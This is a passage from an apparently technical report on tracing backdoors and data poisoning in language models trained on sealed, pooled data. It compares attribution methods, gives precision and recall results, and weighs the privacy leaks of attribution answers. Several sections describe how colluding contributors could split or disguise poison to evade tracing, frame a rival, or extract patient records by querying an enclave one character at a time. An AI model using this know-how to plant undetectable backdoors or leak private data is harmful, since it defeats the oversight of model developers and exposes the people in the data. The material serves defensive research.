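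| Method | What it compares | Toxic records | Time | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words, with rare ones counting for more | 0.292 | Not given | 0.349 |
| Semantic search | Embeddings from a small model | 0.544 | 126 s | 0.279 |
| RepSim | The target model's own representations | 0.404 | 230 s | 0.376 |
| Influcoder | Embeddings trained to imitate gradient scores | 0.646 | 126 s, plus 247 s of preparation | 0.460 |
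| LESS | Gradients of LoRA weights | 0.659 | 4,801 s | 0.499 |

RepSim, the method closest to CalTrain's, did clearly worse than the gradient search on both tests. Kachler and colleagues also observe that influence does not necessarily follow similarity in meaning or representation. But neither test involved a trigger, and gradient scores had no such advantage in Nautival's tests with planted backdoors. For an exact trigger phrase, shared words are probably the best clue, even though BM25 was among the weaker methods in these tests.

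Influcoder seems attractive for an enclave because it is almost as accurate as LESS and stores only 512 numbers per record. Its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data absent from its training set. A backdoor is likely to be unlike the training examples, so Influcoder may fail when an investigator is searching for one.

Fingerprinting a long text also poses a problem that CalTrain's images did not, because a language model produces a separate representation for every token. If the program averages 500 of them into one fingerprint, a five-token trigger may have little effect on the result. Keeping a fingerprint for every token would avoid this but take about 4 TB for the invented pool, assuming each fingerprint has 4,096 two-byte numbers. A program could instead find candidate records with a search that needs little computation, then recompute detailed fingerprints only for those.

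### What would fit in the enclave

These estimates scale the published sizes to one million records of 500 tokens. The last row is a gradient index used for influence estimation.

| Search | What the enclave stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scan | The text | 2 GB |
| Infini-gram | Tokens and their sorted positions | 3.5 GB |
| Infini-gram mini | A compressed index that includes the text | 0.9 GB |
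| SoftMatcha 2 | An index of short word sequences | 8 GB |
| Small-model embeddings | 512 numbers per record | 1 GB |
| Model fingerprints | 4,096 numbers per record | 8 GB |
| Token fingerprints | 4,096 numbers per token | 4 TB |
| Gradient search | A small LoRIF index | 40 GB |

Everything except the token fingerprints would fit comfortably in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The text searches would take little time to prepare. Model fingerprints require one forward pass over all the records, which takes about a third of the arithmetic needed for gradients. Gradients are estimated to take 28 hours on one B200, so the forward pass would take roughly nine hours, or a little over an hour on eight GPUs, not counting the overhead of protection.

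Pretraining data are much harder to accommodate. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) search all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the open language model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Their system runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state disk, and takes 4.46 seconds on average to trace a 458-token response. By their calculation, it makes about 960 random disk reads per token, or roughly 440,000 for such a response.

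An enclave would have to decrypt and check each of these reads, and the machine's owner could see which parts of the disk the enclave read. SoftMatcha 2 should help because it needs only one disk read for each exact lookup, and Yoneda and colleagues found it about 33 times faster than infini-gram. There are no published enclave timings for either system.

### When nobody knows the trigger

Suppose users report that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but nobody has worked out why. One option is to search for the advice itself, since a poisoned record often contains the unwanted answer as well as the trigger. OLMoTrace does this for model outputs in general:

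1. From each position in the response, it finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the training data.
2. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, and keeps those that are long or contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more, and ranks them by their relevance to the whole conversation.

This would work well if the backdoor always produced the same sentence, but badly if it produced gibberish or stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, because the words would then differ each time. The limit of ten documents is also too low for an investigation, which would need to count all 250 poisoned records.

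An investigator could apply the same procedure to the failing prompt instead of the response. An unusual passage that the prompt shares with many records from one contributor would be a good candidate for the trigger, and the investigator could test it by adding it to other prompts. This seems a natural use of the software, though Liu, Blanton and colleagues designed it to trace outputs and did not test it on backdoors.

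Xu and colleagues' method of finding leaked test questions could help match a long trigger that the investigator has only partly recovered. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and count how many occur in the training data. They call a question "suspicious" if at least 20% of its pieces occur and "dirty" if at least 80% do. An attacker could defeat this method by replacing letters with similar-looking ones from another alphabet, since the bytes would no longer match. Converting such letters to a standard form before indexing would make this trick less effective.

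### When the poison doesn't contain a trigger

Some attacks do not use a trigger. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes backdoors from instance-targeted attacks, which make a model give the wrong answer for a few inputs chosen in advance. The attacker might, for example, want a malware detector to overlook one particular program. Searching the training data for that program could return nothing, because the poisoned records can change how the model classifies it without containing it. An indiscriminate attack, which lowers the model's overall accuracy, gives the investigator no specific input to search for.

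UTrace uses gradients to trace targeted attacks. Starting from a single misclassified input, it measures how closely the input's gradient aligns with that of each training record, then combines the scores of each contributor's most relevant records. The system can record gradients during training so that it can still trace an attack when the contributors are no longer available. To save storage, it can record gradients from the final layer or compress them with random projections.

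Rose and colleagues assume that poisoned records must align with the misclassified input more closely than harmless ones, since otherwise they could not change the model's answer. This is plausible for a strong attack, but the same tool must also recognise ordinary errors that nobody planted. They tested UTrace on ten attacks against classifiers, not on text-generating models. Instead of enclaves, it uses secure multi-party computation, in which several servers compute jointly on data split into random-looking shares, so no single server can read the records.

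### When innocent records contain the phrase

A trigger made of ordinary words will also appear in harmless records. If one clean record in 1,000 contains it, each innocent contributor has about 62 matches and the culprit about 312, a clear difference. But contributors use language differently. If a cancer hospital uses the phrase in one record in 100, it has 625 matches, twice as many as the culprit, and anyone who simply counted matches would blame the hospital.

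Searching for both the trigger and the unwanted answer would be much more specific. Infini-gram can already retrieve documents that contain several phrases at once. All 250 poisoned records might match both phrases, while the hospital's ordinary records would match only the trigger. If the unwanted behaviour has no fixed wording, the enclave could run a classifier on the records that contain the trigger and count those whose replies show the behaviour. This needs far less computation than classifying the whole pool.

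Search also works where leave-one-out retraining fails, when more than one contributor supplied records with the same trigger. If contributors 3 and 12 both did, both counts will be high. The enclave can then retrain without all the suspicious records. If the backdoor disappears in five runs, those records as a group very probably caused it. At the high estimate used for retraining, this test takes 5,600 GPU-hours in the enclave, compared with 44,800 for the fixed splits. It also keeps nearly all the clean data in the model. Separating the effects of the two contributors would require further runs.

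Dishonest queries can also lead to false accusations. Someone who knows a hospital's characteristic wording could report it as a trigger, and the search would point to that hospital. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report errors are honest, though they suggest that cryptographic commitments could help protect against those who aren't. For a backdoor, the enclave could first run the model with and without the alleged trigger, and search only if the behaviour changed. This would also make it harder to use the search to probe the hidden data.

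### Do later systems keep a way to trace data?

Later confidential-training systems have mostly concentrated on hiding data and models. *Citadel* assumes that contributors are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the agreed process but try to learn each other's secrets. It therefore assumes that nobody poisons the data. To stop the model's owner from learning about a contributor's records, Citadel adds a random mask to each contributor's gradients. The masks add up to zero, so they cancel out when the system combines the updates:

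**(g₁ + m₁) + (g₂ + m₂) + … + (gₙ + mₙ) = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ**

The enclave that updates the model receives the correct total of the contributors' gradients, but this total doesn't show which contributor pushed the model towards a backdoor. Citadel saves an encrypted copy of the model after every step. If the operator kept every copy and the contributors released their keys, an investigator could later recompute the contributors' gradients.

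Citadel++ considers malicious data but relies on checks before training to keep it out. Three of its privacy protections make malicious records harder to trace after training. The masks on contributors' gradients now add up to a small amount of random noise instead of zero, and each masked gradient looks random on its own. The key service discards the decryption keys after releasing them, so a new run on the same data needs the contributors' involvement. At every step, the code that reads the records runs in a fresh process with an empty file system, so it can't accumulate information about them.

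The last of these would also stop that code from building an attribution index. A recorder such as Traceprop would have to run in the trusted part of Citadel++, which contributors can inspect. The system could still support a phrase search if all contributors agreed, because each contributor's data-handling enclave could search its own records and return only a count.

*CrowdGuard* (2022) uses enclaves to find backdoors during federated training. The central server sends each participant's updated model to enclaves on other participants' machines. These enclaves run the models on local data and look for unusual changes in the hidden layers' outputs. The server removes the suspicious models before combining the rest. This identifies a participant's update as suspicious, which could be useful evidence if the server kept a log, but it doesn't identify the records responsible. It also doesn't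 help with a backdoor that passes the check and is discovered months later.

The controlled-access system of Bing and colleagues would be a more practical base for an investigation. It added less than 5% to the time needed to fine-tune a language model and less than 17% to the time for data analysis. The system also keeps evidence of which operations the engineers ran, which could show that a search followed the rules but not which training data caused a behaviour.

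CalTrain's link between each record and its contributor does not seem to have become a standard feature, although it takes up little space. In the invented case, storing a 32-byte hash and a two-byte contributor number for each of the million records would take 34 MB.

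## How often is the right contributor named?

With open data, an attribution method can make many mistakes and still be useful, because a developer can open the flagged records, see which ones pair the trigger with the unwanted answer, and ignore the rest. At a minute each, checking 1,200 records would take about twenty hours. With pooled data, nobody is allowed to open the records, so nobody can tell a wrong flag from a right one, and a contributor may be accused based on the flags alone.

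Recall and precision are therefore especially important. Recall is the share of the poisoned records that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned. The linear datamodeling score and the other general measures of attribution quality don't give either.

### A small error rate in a million records

Suppose a method flags 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In the invented case, it would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned records and about 1,000 of the 999,750 clean ones. Its precision would be 225/1,225, or about 18%, so more than four in five flagged records would be clean.

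Counting the flags by contributor gives a much clearer answer:

| | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 225 | about 62 | about 287 |
| Each other contributor | 0 | about 62 | about 62 |

An innocent contributor's total would typically vary by about 8 in either direction by chance, so it would almost never reach 100. Even if recall fell to 30%, the culprit would have about 137 flags. A method can therefore identify the right contributor even when most of its individual flags are wrong.

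This calculation assumes that the contributors' shares are the same size and that wrong flags are spread evenly across honest data. The enclave can handle unequal shares fairly easily by comparing the percentage of records flagged in each. But the same number of poisoned records is a smaller percentage of a large share. If the culprit supplied 300,000 of the million records, the method would flag 0.175% of them, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. Small differences between honest contributors' flag rates could then hide the culprit.

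### Tests on planted poison

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built an early tool for tracing an observed attack to the poisoned records behind it. The tool starts from a single input that the model misclassified and works by elimination:

1. For every training record, it estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model unlearned that record.
2. It splits the records into two clusters according to these changes.
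3. It adjusts the model to roughly forget one cluster, then tries the attack input again. If the model is at least as sure of the wrong answer as before, the tool clears that cluster.
4. It repeats this with the remaining records until it can clear no more.

On one image classifier, the loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 before unlearning. It fell to 0.02 after unlearning a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. This gap is wide enough that approximate unlearning works for the search, even though Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably remove poison.

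The tool's precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8% in nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 attack inputs for each. On CIFAR-10, a plain influence function scored below 69% on both measures. The poisoned records that the tool missed seemed to contribute little to the attack. In a test where a pair of glasses was the trigger, removing the missed photos reduced the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photos.

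Results for language models have been much less consistent. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 instructions, 250 of which they had poisoned by adding the trigger "TY" to the start of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. Each attribution method then returned the 250 records it ranked as most suspicious, so precision and recall were equal and random guessing would score 5%.

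Existing gradient methods, including LESS and LoGRA, scored 4 to 8%. The researchers attribute this to how similar the clean and poisoned records were. They also found that gradient size depended heavily on response length, which can distort the scores.

RepT, the paper's own method, scored 99.7 to 99.9%. For each record, it stores the model's internal representation of the last token in the prompt and a gradient showing how that representation should change to start the response. It then looks for training records whose stored numbers resemble those of the failing prompt. At about 14 KB per record, the hypothetical pool would need 14 GB, which would fit in an enclave.

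The table includes two easier tasks from the same study, finding openly harmful responses and finding false facts. The ranges cover the three language models.

| Source | Models | Planted data | Share of training data | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | Backdoor | 10% | Elimination | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Shan and colleagues | Inception ResNet (ImageNet) | Backdoor | 10% | Elimination | 99.1% | 99.1% |
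| Shan and colleagues | ResNet-50 (faces) | Backdoor with glasses | 10% | Elimination | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B | Backdoor | 5% | Best gradient method | 5–8% | 5–8% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | The same | Backdoor | 5% | RepT | 99.7–99.9% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | The same | Harmful responses | 5% | Best gradient method | 24–29% | 24–29% |
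| Li, Zhao and colleagues | The same | Harmful responses | 5% | RepT | 97–99% | 97–99% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | The same | False facts | 10% | Best gradient method | 34–53% | 34–53% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | The same | False facts | 10% | RepT | 88–98% | 88–98% |

RepT's scores are impressive, but its inventors ran the comparison, and every backdoor test used the same trigger in the same position. Someone else should repeat the tests with other triggers. The failure of the gradient methods also matters for the invented case, because an enclave could easily run LoGRA on a million records and still produce no evidence of who planted a backdoor like this one.

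*ProtegoFed* (2026) filters poisoned samples out of federated fine-tuning, where they may be scattered across many participants. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to or above 90% on two question-answering datasets. An older method, CUBE, missed most or all of the poisoned samples. CUBE trains a helper model on each participant's own data, and a small share may not be enough for that. A system that gives each contributor a separate enclave could have the same problem.

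### Harm that nobody planted

Training data can damage a model even without an attacker. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could link such answers to the code. They scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well each example's gradient aligned with those of the model's harmful answers.

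On a fine-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. On a Qwen coding model, the figure was 60.4%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers did not report precision or recall. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 0.1% of secure examples would catch roughly 6% of insecure ones on Mistral and 0.3% on Qwen.

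In the invented case, 6% recall would give the culprit about 78 flags, compared with 62 for each of the other contributors. One of the fifteen innocent contributors could easily get more than 78 by chance, and the culprit would come first only about 57% of the time. With the Qwen figure, the culprit would gain roughly one flag.

Gradient scores this weak can still help repair a model. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, and removed the top 20%. An automated jailbreak then succeeded against a small Qwen model 37% of the time instead of 47.7%. Discarding thousands of harmless public examples does little damage, but a contributor wrongly accused in an investigation may lose its place in the project.

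### A fixed number of poisoned records in a growing pool

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. But a larger pool contains more clean records that a method might wrongly flag, so precision measured on a small, heavily poisoned dataset will overstate precision on a large one.

In Shan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, precision of 99.5% corresponds to about 25 wrong flags among 45,000 clean images, or 0.055%. At the same rates, the invented pool would produce about 550 wrong flags and 247 right ones, so precision would fall to 31%. The same conversion for RepT gives 50 to 160 wrong flags and precision of roughly 60 to 80%, but that estimate is shaky because it relies on an average of less than one wrong flag per query.

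Naming the right contributor is much harder in pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were of similar length, the training set would contain about 155 million documents. A method with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 155,000 clean ones.

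Counting flags by contributor no longer reliably identifies the culprit at this size. Sixteen equal contributors would each have about 9,700 wrong flags, and the culprit would have 225 more. An innocent contributor whose data drew 3% more wrong flags than average would have more flags than the culprit. To match the precision in the smaller example, the method would have to wrongly flag 155 times fewer clean records.

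### Scoring contributors directly

Rose and colleagues' UTrace identifies contributors rather than individual records by averaging the scores of each contributor's most suspicious records. Averaging about 32 records per contributor worked well for CIFAR-10. Using fewer than 16 could miss the poison, and using too many let clean records outweigh it.

The main tests of UTrace used ten contributors with nearly equal shares of the data, one to four of them malicious. The researchers set the accusation threshold by measuring the scores that ordinary mistakes produced on models trained with clean data, aiming for a false-accusation rate of 0.1%. The table shows how many of the malicious contributors UTrace accused in attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

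| Attack | Labels on the poisoned images | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (backdoor) | False | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | False | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew (one chosen input) | Correct | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | Correct | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace was much less successful when the poisoned images had correct labels. The attacker changes these images only slightly, so they are hard to distinguish from normal data. A comparable attack on text would use records whose answers all look reasonable.

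With one malicious contributor, UTrace always ranked the culprit first in the Witches' Brew attack, but the culprit's score reached the threshold for an accusation only half the time. A ranking is useful for deciding whom to investigate first, but an accusation needs a threshold because a ranking always puts someone first, even when the fault has nothing to do with poison.

Small error rates also add up over repeated investigations. If each contributor has an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely accused in each investigation, an operator that investigates fifty ordinary faults in a pool of sixteen has a 55% chance of wrongly accusing somebody. The operator could first check whether poison caused the fault. Shan and colleagues tested their tool on 2,500 errors with other causes, including attacks that manipulate only the input, and it correctly classified all of them as not due to poisoning.

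### When honest data draw more flags

The clear result in the invented case depends heavily on wrong flags being spread evenly across hospitals. If the method flagged 0.5% of an innocent hospital's clean records instead of 0.1%, that hospital would have about 312 flags, more than the culprit's 287.

Differences this large are realistic. When Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 by gradient, they removed 7.9% of one set of mathematics problems and 19.4% of another. A language model that judged the text for safety removed about 15% of each. A stricter cut-off would increase the ratio between the two sets. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 0.1% of the first set flags about 0.55% of the second. Two honest contributors could therefore be flagged at such different rates just because they supplied different mathematics problems.

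The removed examples also looked harmless, and included failed attempts to run Python code and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these features weaken safety. In a confidential pool, the investigator would see only that one contributor had far more flags than the others.

Data supplied to make the model safer may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the clean data included harmful questions followed by refusals, which differed from the poisoned records mainly in the trigger and the answer. An honest contributor that specialised in such refusals might be wrongly flagged many times. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which introduces the tracing tool FLForensics, found a related weakness in defences that run during training. These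 defences often worked poorly when participants' data differed greatly.

One possible correction is to measure each contributor's normal flag rate. The enclave would run the same method on many similar prompts without the trigger, count each contributor's flags, and look for an increase when the trigger is present. A hospital with unusual records should have a high count with or without the trigger. UTrace already uses ordinary errors to set its threshold, but a separate baseline for each contributor still needs testing.

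Combining two methods should also help. In the earlier example, a phrase search found 625 matches in the records of a cancer hospital that used the trigger phrase innocently. If a second method wrongly flagged even 10% of those matches, both methods would flag only about 62 of the hospital's records, compared with about 225 of the culprit's. The combination works less well if the same feature of the hospital's writing causes both methods' errors.

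### Contributors who adapt

A contributor who knows how the tracing works can design poison to evade it. Shan and colleagues tried several countermeasures, such as making poisoned records resemble clean ones and adding harmless records to confuse the clustering. Most reduced precision and recall by less than four percentage points. The largest drop in precision, to 94.1%, came when the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Hiding the poison generally made it less effective, which gives the investigator some protection.

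Other methods are easier to evade. Rose and colleagues designed attacks against tracing by approximate unlearning. Under the strongest attack, unlearning identified a lone culprit in 0.6% of cases, while UTrace did so in 99.8%. But the attacks were not designed to evade UTrace. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to plant poison whose gradients do not align with the resulting error, which would violate UTrace's basic assumption.

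Splitting the poison between several contributors is simpler and needs no knowledge of the method. If four colluding contributors divided the 250 records, each would have about 118 flags instead of 287. A count of 118 would still stand out if wrong flags were spread evenly across contributors, but normal differences between honest contributors could easily hide it.

Participants can also manipulate scores that measure how useful their data are. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that one participant in federated learning could substantially raise its own score. The model stayed as accurate as before, and checks for abnormal updates did not detect the manipulation. Most honest participants' scores fell, though a few stayed the same or rose slightly.

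The attacker in these experiments wanted credit, so the experiments don't show that a culprit could avoid blame. They do show that one participant can change other participants' scores without touching their data. If an agreement uses such scores to identify both valuable contributors and suspects, the manipulation could affect both decisions. Gao and colleagues warn that systems may misidentify harmful actors.

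Confidential training should make this attack harder. The federated attacker adapted its data to each new version of the shared model, but contributors to a sealed pool commit their records before training starts and need not see any intermediate model. Other kinds of manipulation may still be possible, because Gao and colleagues also cite earlier work that inflated the value of individual records in ordinary central training.

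### Making an innocent contributor look guilty

Shan and colleagues describe a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker designs the misclassified input so that the tracing tool blames an innocent party. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to cause the error and mislead the tool at the same time. They did not test it, and the FLForensics paper also leaves deliberately misleading inputs for future work.

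Sealing the records gives some protection, because an attacker cannot read the data of the contributor it wants to frame. But partial knowledge might be enough. Hospitals know each other's specialities, so an attacker could write poisoned records that resemble a rival's. An attribution method based on similarity might then flag many of the rival's clean records along with the poisoned ones.

Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments, which the deployed model could use to record each input and output so that nobody could change the record later. This would prevent a person from reporting a failure that never happened, but an attacker could still give the real model a carefully designed prompt and report its genuine answer.

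When a backdoor's trigger is known, the investigator can write many new, unrelated prompts that contain it. If the flags point to one contributor across these prompts, the wording of the original report is unlikely to be the reason. The person who reported the failure should have no part in choosing the prompts.

Retraining without the accused contributor's data is a stronger check. If a misleading prompt or an imitation of the contributor's style caused the accusation, the backdoor will survive in the new model. Five such runs seem a reasonable precaution before expelling a member or going to court. But a backdoor planted by several contributors could survive too, so its survival clears the accused only if the investigator has ruled out other sources.

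Retraining cannot detect that a contributor was framed if the attacker put the poison in that contributor's own share, because the attribution would correctly identify the share containing the poison. Shan and colleagues therefore recommend reliable, tamper-resistant records of where the data came from, and a human check before any lasting decision. In the pooled case, the accused contributor would have to do much of that checking itself, because only it may read its records.

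## What does the answer reveal about the hidden data?

An enclave hides the records while a program works on them, but it doesn't protect what the program sends out. If the contributors approved a program that printed patient records, it would run with a valid attestation, and the patients' details would leave the enclave. The contributors therefore have to agree on the form of the answer as well as on the code.

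The table lists possible answers in the invented case, from least to most revealing. The limits are in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and they assume four-byte scores and 2 KB records.

| Answer | Most it can carry | What a recipient could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor's name | 4 bits | Whose share probably caused the fault |
| A count for each contributor | 255 bits | How many records match, and whether any do |
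| A score for each contributor | 512 bits | Small changes that single records cause |
| 250 record numbers, in order | 5,000 bits | Which records respond to the same queries |
| A score for every record | 32 million bits | How strongly each record responds to a query |
| The text of 250 records | 4 million bits | Everything in those records |

The number of bits an answer reveals is only a rough guide to the harm. The text of 250 records takes up less space than a million scores, but anyone who sees it can understand it.

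### How small answers add up

An answer that names one of sixteen contributors reveals at most four bits of information, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of sixteen. Allowing "no clear answer" as well raises the limit to 4.1 bits. This is very little for a single investigation, but singling out one record in a million takes only 20 bits, and someone who could choose the queries might in principle collect that many from five answers.

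Free string search makes it easy to learn about individuals in the hidden data. If the enclave accepts any phrase and names the contributor with the most matching records, a user could enter a patient's name instead of a trigger. If the answer is a cancer hospital, that single query has revealed something about the patient's health.

The user could then read the rest of the record one character at a time. If the patient's name is followed by "diagnosis:", the user submits that phrase with each possible next character, and only the right one returns a match. With about 30 characters to try at each position, 200 characters of text would take at most 6,000 queries. The attack would take at most 40 minutes at Infini-gram mini's speed of 0.4 seconds or less per count.

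The enclave could refuse to answer unless at least 20 records match. This would stop the simplest version of the attack, but a contributor could plan ahead and put 19 records with the patient's name in its own share. The enclave would then answer only if somebody else's record matched too.

With influence estimation, a user can run a similar test without knowing the record's exact wording. The user submits a patient's record as the behaviour to explain, and the enclave returns the name of the contributor whose data most helped the model predict it. That contributor probably supplied the record or something very similar.

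### When the answer includes records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested explanations that return the training records with the most influence on a prediction. They trained simple linear classifiers on three small datasets: photos of dogs and fish, records of adults' incomes, and hospital records. For these models, they could measure influence exactly by retraining without each record.

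They then submitted every training record as a query and checked whether it appeared among the 1, 5 or 10 records most influential for that query. If it did, the explanation proved that the record was in the training set, with no false positives. The last column of the table shows a stronger attack, which recovers records that the attacker didn't know beforehand.

| Dataset | Training records | In its own top 1 | In its own top 5 | In its own top 10 | Recovered by chosen queries |
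|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog/Fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% | 99.4% |
| Adult | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% | 4.0% |

Unusual records were often easier to expose. Birds made up 0.6% of the Dog/Fish photos, and 84% of them appeared in their own top five. So did every record of a child under ten in the Hospital data, although each run had only about four. But in the Adult data, only 1% of the records of people under 20 appeared in their own top five. As the training set grew, the share of records exposed fell slowly, but the number rose.

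*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) gives a general reason for this. The records most at risk are those that strongly influence the model's parameters and that the model fits poorly. Attribution methods tend to rank such records highly, so their answers concentrate on the people who are easiest to identify.

Random queries are a poor way to recover unknown records, because the same few unusual records strongly influence almost every prediction. Shokri and colleagues made 1,000 random queries, each returning ten records, and found less than 2% of the Dog/Fish photos. Their stronger attack used each answer to work out inputs on which the records already found would have no influence, so querying such an input had to return a new record.

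This attack can recover roughly as many records as the data have features. Dog/Fish had 2,048 features per photo, which is more than its number of photos, while Adult had 104 features and Hospital had 127. The attack relies on the simple geometry of linear models, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model.

An enclave that returned record numbers instead of text would prevent this kind of reconstruction, but a user could still test whether a particular patient's record was in the pool. They could split the record in half and submit the halves separately. If the same number ranked first both times, the record would probably be in the pool.

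### What scores reveal about other people's records

Even giving each contributor only the scores of its own records isn't safe. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* by attacking KNN-Shapley, which values each record by its contribution to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier labels an input according to the *K* training records closest to it.

The attack works as follows:

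1. The attacker makes a copy of the target's record, submits it as its own contribution and receives a score for it.
2. If the original is also in the pool, the two copies do the same job, so each is usually worth less.
3. The attacker draws 32 similar datasets and computes the copy's score in each, once with the original present and once without it.
4. It compares the real score with both sets and decides which it fits better.

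Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on 200 records in the private dataset and 200 outside it. They measured how often the attack rated a random member above a random non-member, where chance would give 0.5. Across nine datasets and eight values of *K*, the results ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and most were below 0.65. The attack is therefore fairly weak, but the researchers meant it only as a demonstration and expect better attacks to be possible. Contributors could also pool their scores to learn more about everyone else's data.

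In the hypothetical case, an attacker would have to plant the copy before training. A contributor can easily do this, since it chooses its own records and nobody else is allowed to read them.

An attacker who sees many scores can mount stronger attacks. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where a developer uses private images to choose useful public ones for training. The developer publishes a score for each public image, and the attacker tries to work out which private images guided the choice. This task differs from tracing a fault, but one of the scoring methods was TRAK, which compares compressed gradients much as LoGRA does.

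With 1,000 private images and no added noise, the attack on TRAK identified every private image while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack on scores based on the nearest private image identified 98.4%. Publishing only the list of selected images, without scores, still exposed every private image that had affected the nearest-neighbour selection, so rounding scores to "yes" or "no" is not enough protection.

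TRAK's scores are vulnerable because each is an average of many records' separate effects. Suppose an attacker suspects that three records, A, B and C, may be in a contributor's share, and calculates that they would add 3, 5 and 4 to its score. If nothing else contributes and the total is 7, the share must contain A and C but not B. Real totals include the effects of thousands of unknown records, but the attacker gets another equation from every further query. Wahdany and colleagues solved such equations by least squares, a standard best-fit method.

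The same arithmetic applies to each contributor's total influence score. An attacker would need the model, or a close substitute, to calculate what each suspected record would add to that total. The operator has the model and may also know which patients to look for.

Averaging over a larger private set gives some protection. In the main tests, it brought attacks on TRAK close to chance. However, in another experiment with 25,000 private images, the attack scored about 0.94, where chance is 0.5, so a large share of records does not guarantee safety.

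Leaving out the most exposed records doesn't solve the problem either. When Wahdany and colleagues removed the most vulnerable 5% of private images from the nearest-neighbour system, more than 80% of the remaining ones became easier to attack. The removed images had determined the scores of 31% of the public pool, and other private images then determined those scores instead.

### Comparing the model before and after

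Counterfactual retraining also produces a second model. According to *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022), someone who sees a model before and after a record is deleted may learn more about that record than if it had stayed in the training data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions of deleted records from linear regression models.

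Linear regression is especially easy to attack because a record's gradient is its values multiplied by the model's error on it. Removing the record shifts the model's parameters in a direction that depends on that gradient and the curvature of the loss. Anyone who knows the curvature can work backwards from the shift to the record's values, up to a scaling factor.

Individual records are much harder to recover from a language model retrained without 62,500 records, because the difference between the original and retrained models mixes the effects of all those records. Comparing the models could still reveal a lot about the contributor's data in general, such as which diseases the hospital treats. The enclave should therefore test the trigger on the retrained models internally, report the result and delete the models. Some risk remains when an operator replaces its faulty model with a repaired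 one, because it will have both versions to compare.

### Why differential privacy fits record scores badly

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit what an answer reveals, whatever the attacker already knows. A program satisfies it if, for any set of possible answers,

**probability with a record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ**

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. A lower ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowed chance of failure. At ε = 0.5, one record can change the probability of an answer by at most a factor of 1.65, apart from δ.

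Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise to the answer. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the largest change any one record could cause. A count of matching records has a sensitivity of one, but Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) explain in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that the sensitivity of an influence score has no natural limit.

The main problem is that the influence formula divides each part of a gradient by the curvature in that direction, and neural networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Dividing by a curvature of 0.01 multiplies that part of the gradient by 100, and smaller curvatures multiply it by more. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Fu and colleagues found that most curvature values were between −0.01 and 0.01. Because curvature can be arbitrarily close to zero, one record's possible effect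 on a score is unbounded.

Influence methods usually add λ to the curvature, but this only partly solves the problem. If the curvature cannot be negative, adding λ caps the multiplication at 1/λ. Typical values of λ are between 0.001 and 0.1, so the cap is between 10 and 1,000, which is still far too high for useful scores. The exact curvature can be negative, and then there may be no cap. For example, a curvature of −0.01 and a λ of 0.01 add up to zero, and division by zero is undefined.

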